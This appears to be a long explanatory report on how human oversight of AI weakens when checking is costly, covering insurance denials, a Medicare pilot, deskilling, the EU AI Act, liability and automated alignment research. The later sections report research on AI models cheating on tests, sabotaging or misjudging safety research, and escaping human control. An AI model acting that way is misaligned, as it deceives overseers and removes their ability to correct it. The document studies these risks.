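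In principle, debate could help most in law and medicine, where many questions have no mechanical check. A lawyer could read the best case against a memo's conclusion before deciding how much research to redo. In coding, running the program is usually more informative than debating it. None of these experiments measured whether debate led anyone to use AI more. The gap in ability between judge and AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites tests of several oversight methods in which debate worked best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

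## What happens to human oversight when AI is deployed where checking is expensive

Laws and company rules often require a person to approve an AI's output even when a proper check would take a long time. An organisation can comply with little effort if that person approves the output without really checking it. The clearest records of this come from American health insurance, starting with a program much older than ChatGPT.

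### Doctors who signed denials in seconds

In many US states, a doctor at the insurance company must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. A program called PXDX compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If the two didn't match, a doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch with others and without opening the patient's file. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

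That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time.

Cigna's PXDX was a simple lookup, not AI in today's sense, but it shifted the cost of unchecked mistakes from the insurer to patients. Reviewing and denying a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims without looking at them. For one nerve test, it expected PXDX to reject 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review would probably have cost more than that. Cigna skipped the review both before and after the change, and it expected only 5% of patients whose claims were denied to appeal.

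Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong. According to a later ProPublica article, the chair of a House committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. But those were different decisions, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment and couldn't deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated.

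Since January 2026, a Medicare pilot called WISeR has required doctors in six states to get advance approval for 13 services. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a clinician must review every refusal. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, Hanson reported in Newsweek in November (*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

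There is no public data on how long the clinicians spend on each refusal, so their review may be thorough or nominal. The payment rules encourage nominal review. A company loses its fee if the patient wins an appeal, but low quality scores reduce its pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

Suppose a company would refuse 100 requests of equal value, 20 of them wrongly. If its clinicians catch all 20 mistakes, it earns 80 fees. If they catch none and patients win 5 appeals, it earns 95 fees minus a penalty of at most 10%, which leaves at least 85.5. Even before counting what the company saves by skipping review, it earns more from careful review only if patients would otherwise overturn at least 12 of the 20 wrong refusals.

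Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Medicare questioned Virtix's pattern of denials in March. But the pilot targets services that Medicare considers prone to waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. Hanson also points out that the published letters between Medicare and the companies don't show that patients lost care they needed.

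In Ohio, the pressure to launch led to the opposite mistake. About a month before the start date, the contractor, Innovaccer, warned that its software was unfinished. Medicare kept the start date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

### When other people have to do the checking

WISeR has also created work for hospitals. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. Hospitals said they had added staff to handle the paperwork.

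*AI Debt* describes a similar shift in ordinary office work and teaching. The best-known figures come from a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), reported in the Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't move the task forward. They said they spent almost two hours dealing with each case. The researchers estimated that this time cost $186 a month for each person affected.

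These figures are rough. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and they estimated the lost time from memory. The survey doesn't show how much time people lose to bad work by colleagues who don't use AI, or how much time senders save by using it. If a sender saves three hours and the recipient loses two, the firm still gains an hour, however unfair that is to the recipient. BetterUp, whose research arm ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells coaching to employers.

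Open-source projects have better records because they can count how many reports turn out to be true. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in the program. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports once described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Volunteers had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Stenberg blamed AI-written reports for much of the decline and ended the payments in January 2026. This reduced the incentive to send careless reports, but it also removed a reward for careful work.

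Courts have sometimes shifted the cost of checking to the sender by making lawyers who filed false citations pay the opponents who exposed them. This works only when the recipient notices the error and can prove who made it.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A person who relies on AI may gradually get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The most cited evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, and compared the three months before the change with the three months after it.

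| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training can't explain the drop.

However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before the centres introduced it. Either they had lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for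 it, or something else lowered detection in both groups. A better study would also follow doctors at similar centres that didn't introduce AI.

The study measured how well doctors work without AI, so even if the loss is real, it doesn't establish that they have become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen might miss the same polyps the AI misses, but these data can't confirm that.

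How much skill people keep probably depends on what is left for them to do. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that professional and technical workers increasingly supervise AI instead of doing the work themselves. Some of the new roles consist of tedious reading, while others involve interpreting results and solving problems. The tedious roles are often cheaper to set up. Companies using similar technology made different choices, and the study recommends designing jobs so that people keep learning.

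### Blame for errors that nobody could see

Reviewers may be blamed for missing an error even if they had little chance of seeing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The British Post Office scandal is an extreme case, though it involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI. From 1999, local branch managers had to use a system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. Nobody had hired the managers to check the software, but their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the managers couldn't see the data that would have exposed the faults. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting,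 and Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a recent randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, which suggests that doctors could fail to notice when an AI they use becomes less reliable. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 6 mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

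In the last round the AI was always wrong, so the physicians must have overruled it more than half the time. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in that round, which may have made the task hard even without AI. Having physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help: they scored 52% in the last round, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that this was a laboratory task, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

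If such an error harmed a real patient, the record would show that a physician had seen the AI's answer and accepted it. A hospital that can cite that record has less reason to pay for better checks.

### When AI does the research on AI

AI companies also have to decide how much to check in their own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

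AI may not speed up all research equally. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. His 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research by how people judge its results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improved | Raising a benchmark score |
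| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging whether a plan for controlling a future system would work |

A lot of the work on making models more capable has results that are easy to check. Some safety research does too, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests, but safety also depends on questions that even experts often disagree about for years. If AI speeds up research mainly where results are easy to check, it will advance capabilities more than safety.

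Suppose a lab completes 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects a year. AI increases the number of capability projects tenfold, to 1,000, but safety projects only double, to 40, because there are too few reviewers. The lab does more safety research than before, but the share of its projects that are about safety falls from about 17% to less than 4%.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about wrong results than slow ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if none of them were deliberately sabotaging the work. People might then release a dangerous system because they believed it was safe.

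Oversight is difficult partly because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to measure a substitute, such as honesty, and judge whether it is good enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this as a task without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Someone also has to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing and whether they cover enough of the risks. Hiring more reviewers would help little if they tended to make the same mistakes.

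Carlsmith is more optimistic because much safety research is experimental, and people have a good record of judging experiments in fields such as physics and biology. Experiments on AI models also run faster than most in those fields, and safety experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments.

Second, capability research also requires judgements that are hard to check, such as which experiment to run next, and this slows it down too. Companies that want to automate other kinds of work have commercial reasons to solve the problem. Carlsmith admits that their solutions might come too late, or might not be reliable enough for safety research, where a mistake could do more damage.

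AI could help people find better ways to check conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. But each test needs a known answer or a planted mistake, so a method that works there might still fail on a safety plan whose flaws nobody knows.

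Another objection, which Carlsmith restates in a reply to a critic, is that developers can train AI for most work by giving low scores to bad results, but they can't give a low score for the failure that matters most in alignment, because by then the AI would have taken control. A failed attempt to make a model more capable, by contrast, usually wastes only time and money.

There isn't yet enough public evidence to tell whether automation favours capability research over safety research. METR, which ran the programming trials described earlier, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan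 and Huamani, 2026). Well-specified tasks are usually the easiest to check, which fits the argument. But without a similar estimate for safety research, the two can't be compared.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

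### Does a legal duty to oversee AI help?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Under Article 14, companies must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, reject its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

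Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a detection rate. An organisation could therefore comply with the wording of the rules by using a trained employee who has the authority to overrule the system but too many decisions to review any of them properly. A court might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but that would take years and depend on someone bringing a case.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, so the delay gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

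In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that would otherwise look too risky because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

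Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start. An agency could collect that evidence with an experiment like the one with heart sounds, though it would need to test its own staff on realistic cases. Green's proposal would change agencies' incentives more than a required signature does, because an agency couldn't use the system without showing that its checks work. It would also block some useful systems whose oversight is hard to test, and small agencies might not be able to afford the studies.

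Green's criticism is weaker against Article 14 than against a rule that only requires a person to sign off, because Article 14 also covers how the system is designed. Showing reviewers the evidence behind each recommendation makes checking easier, as the maze experiments found. But the article still assumes that people can effectively oversee every high-risk system if it is designed well, which Green disputes.

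A Colorado rule will make nominal human review harder to defend. From January 2027, if an AI scores or ranks a job applicant and someone at the employer sees the result before or while deciding, the state will presume that the result influenced the decision. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that employers need evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree to rebut this presumption. A record of 1.2 seconds per applicant would count against the employer. Recruiters could still leave a file open for five minutes without reading it, so a better test would be to plant some clearly wrong scores and see how many they catch.

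### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for the errors they let through gives them a reason to check. In the earlier example of the 400-minute task, a missed error loses 2,000 minutes. If the AI is right 70% of the time, checking is worthwhile for the decision-maker once they bear about 820 minutes of that loss. Liability can therefore make checking worthwhile even if it covers only about 41% of the harm, or if victims recover the full amount in about 41% of cases.

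Many victims recover nothing, because they don't know that AI was involved or the sum isn't worth a lawsuit. Class actions can help by combining small claims. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, alleging that PXDX broke the state's rule requiring insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly.

Oversight also depends on who is liable for mistakes. If the reviewer is liable and the firm isn't, the firm can keep giving reviewers too many cases. In Europe, new product liability rules apply to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless, which gives makers a stronger reason to test their systems. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who wrongly loses a job or a loan can't use them. They also do little to make the firms that use AI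 check its output.

Insurance can again weaken the incentive to check. If a policy in the example covers all losses beyond the first 500 minutes, the firm is better off never checking. An insurer can prevent this by charging less to firms that can prove they check, or by refusing to cover those that don't. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini expects some companies to sell guarantees on AI output, which he calls "liability as a service". A company that guarantees thousands of outputs can measure error rates that a single customer couldn't.

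Some insurers would rather not cover the risk at all, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the firm, which gives a large company a strong reason to check. It may have little effect on a small firm that one big claim would bankrupt anyway, because the victim bears any loss beyond what the firm owns. Insurers also need data on errors before they can set a fair price for good checking, so exclusions may be common until someone collects that data.

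### Expanding only after the checks have worked

Deploying AI in stages, as in Utah's prescribing pilots, gives a company a reason to check the AI's work, because the company can't expand until it has shown good results. It also gives the company a reason to make the results look good, so someone else should choose the cases and judge them. Once the last stage begins, the company no longer gains by checking, unless the regulator can move it back a stage.

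WISeR had far less of this protection. It began in all six states only six months after Medicare announced it, before at least one contractor had finished its software. Planning documents obtained by EFF already list services Medicare might add, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Under a staged approach, Medicare would first have independent doctors review a sample of the refusals, and would add urgent services only if the doctors found few errors.

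Some AI developers want a similar rule for their own research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems build their successors, rare cases of misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs agree on capability limits for their models and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

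In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers how to measure those limits. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It helps forecast how strong a model will be, but it leaves out everything the model learns after pretraining. A lab could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable, without getting any better at monitoring them. The commitments would also be voluntary, and a lab that kept to them while its rivals didn't would fall behind.
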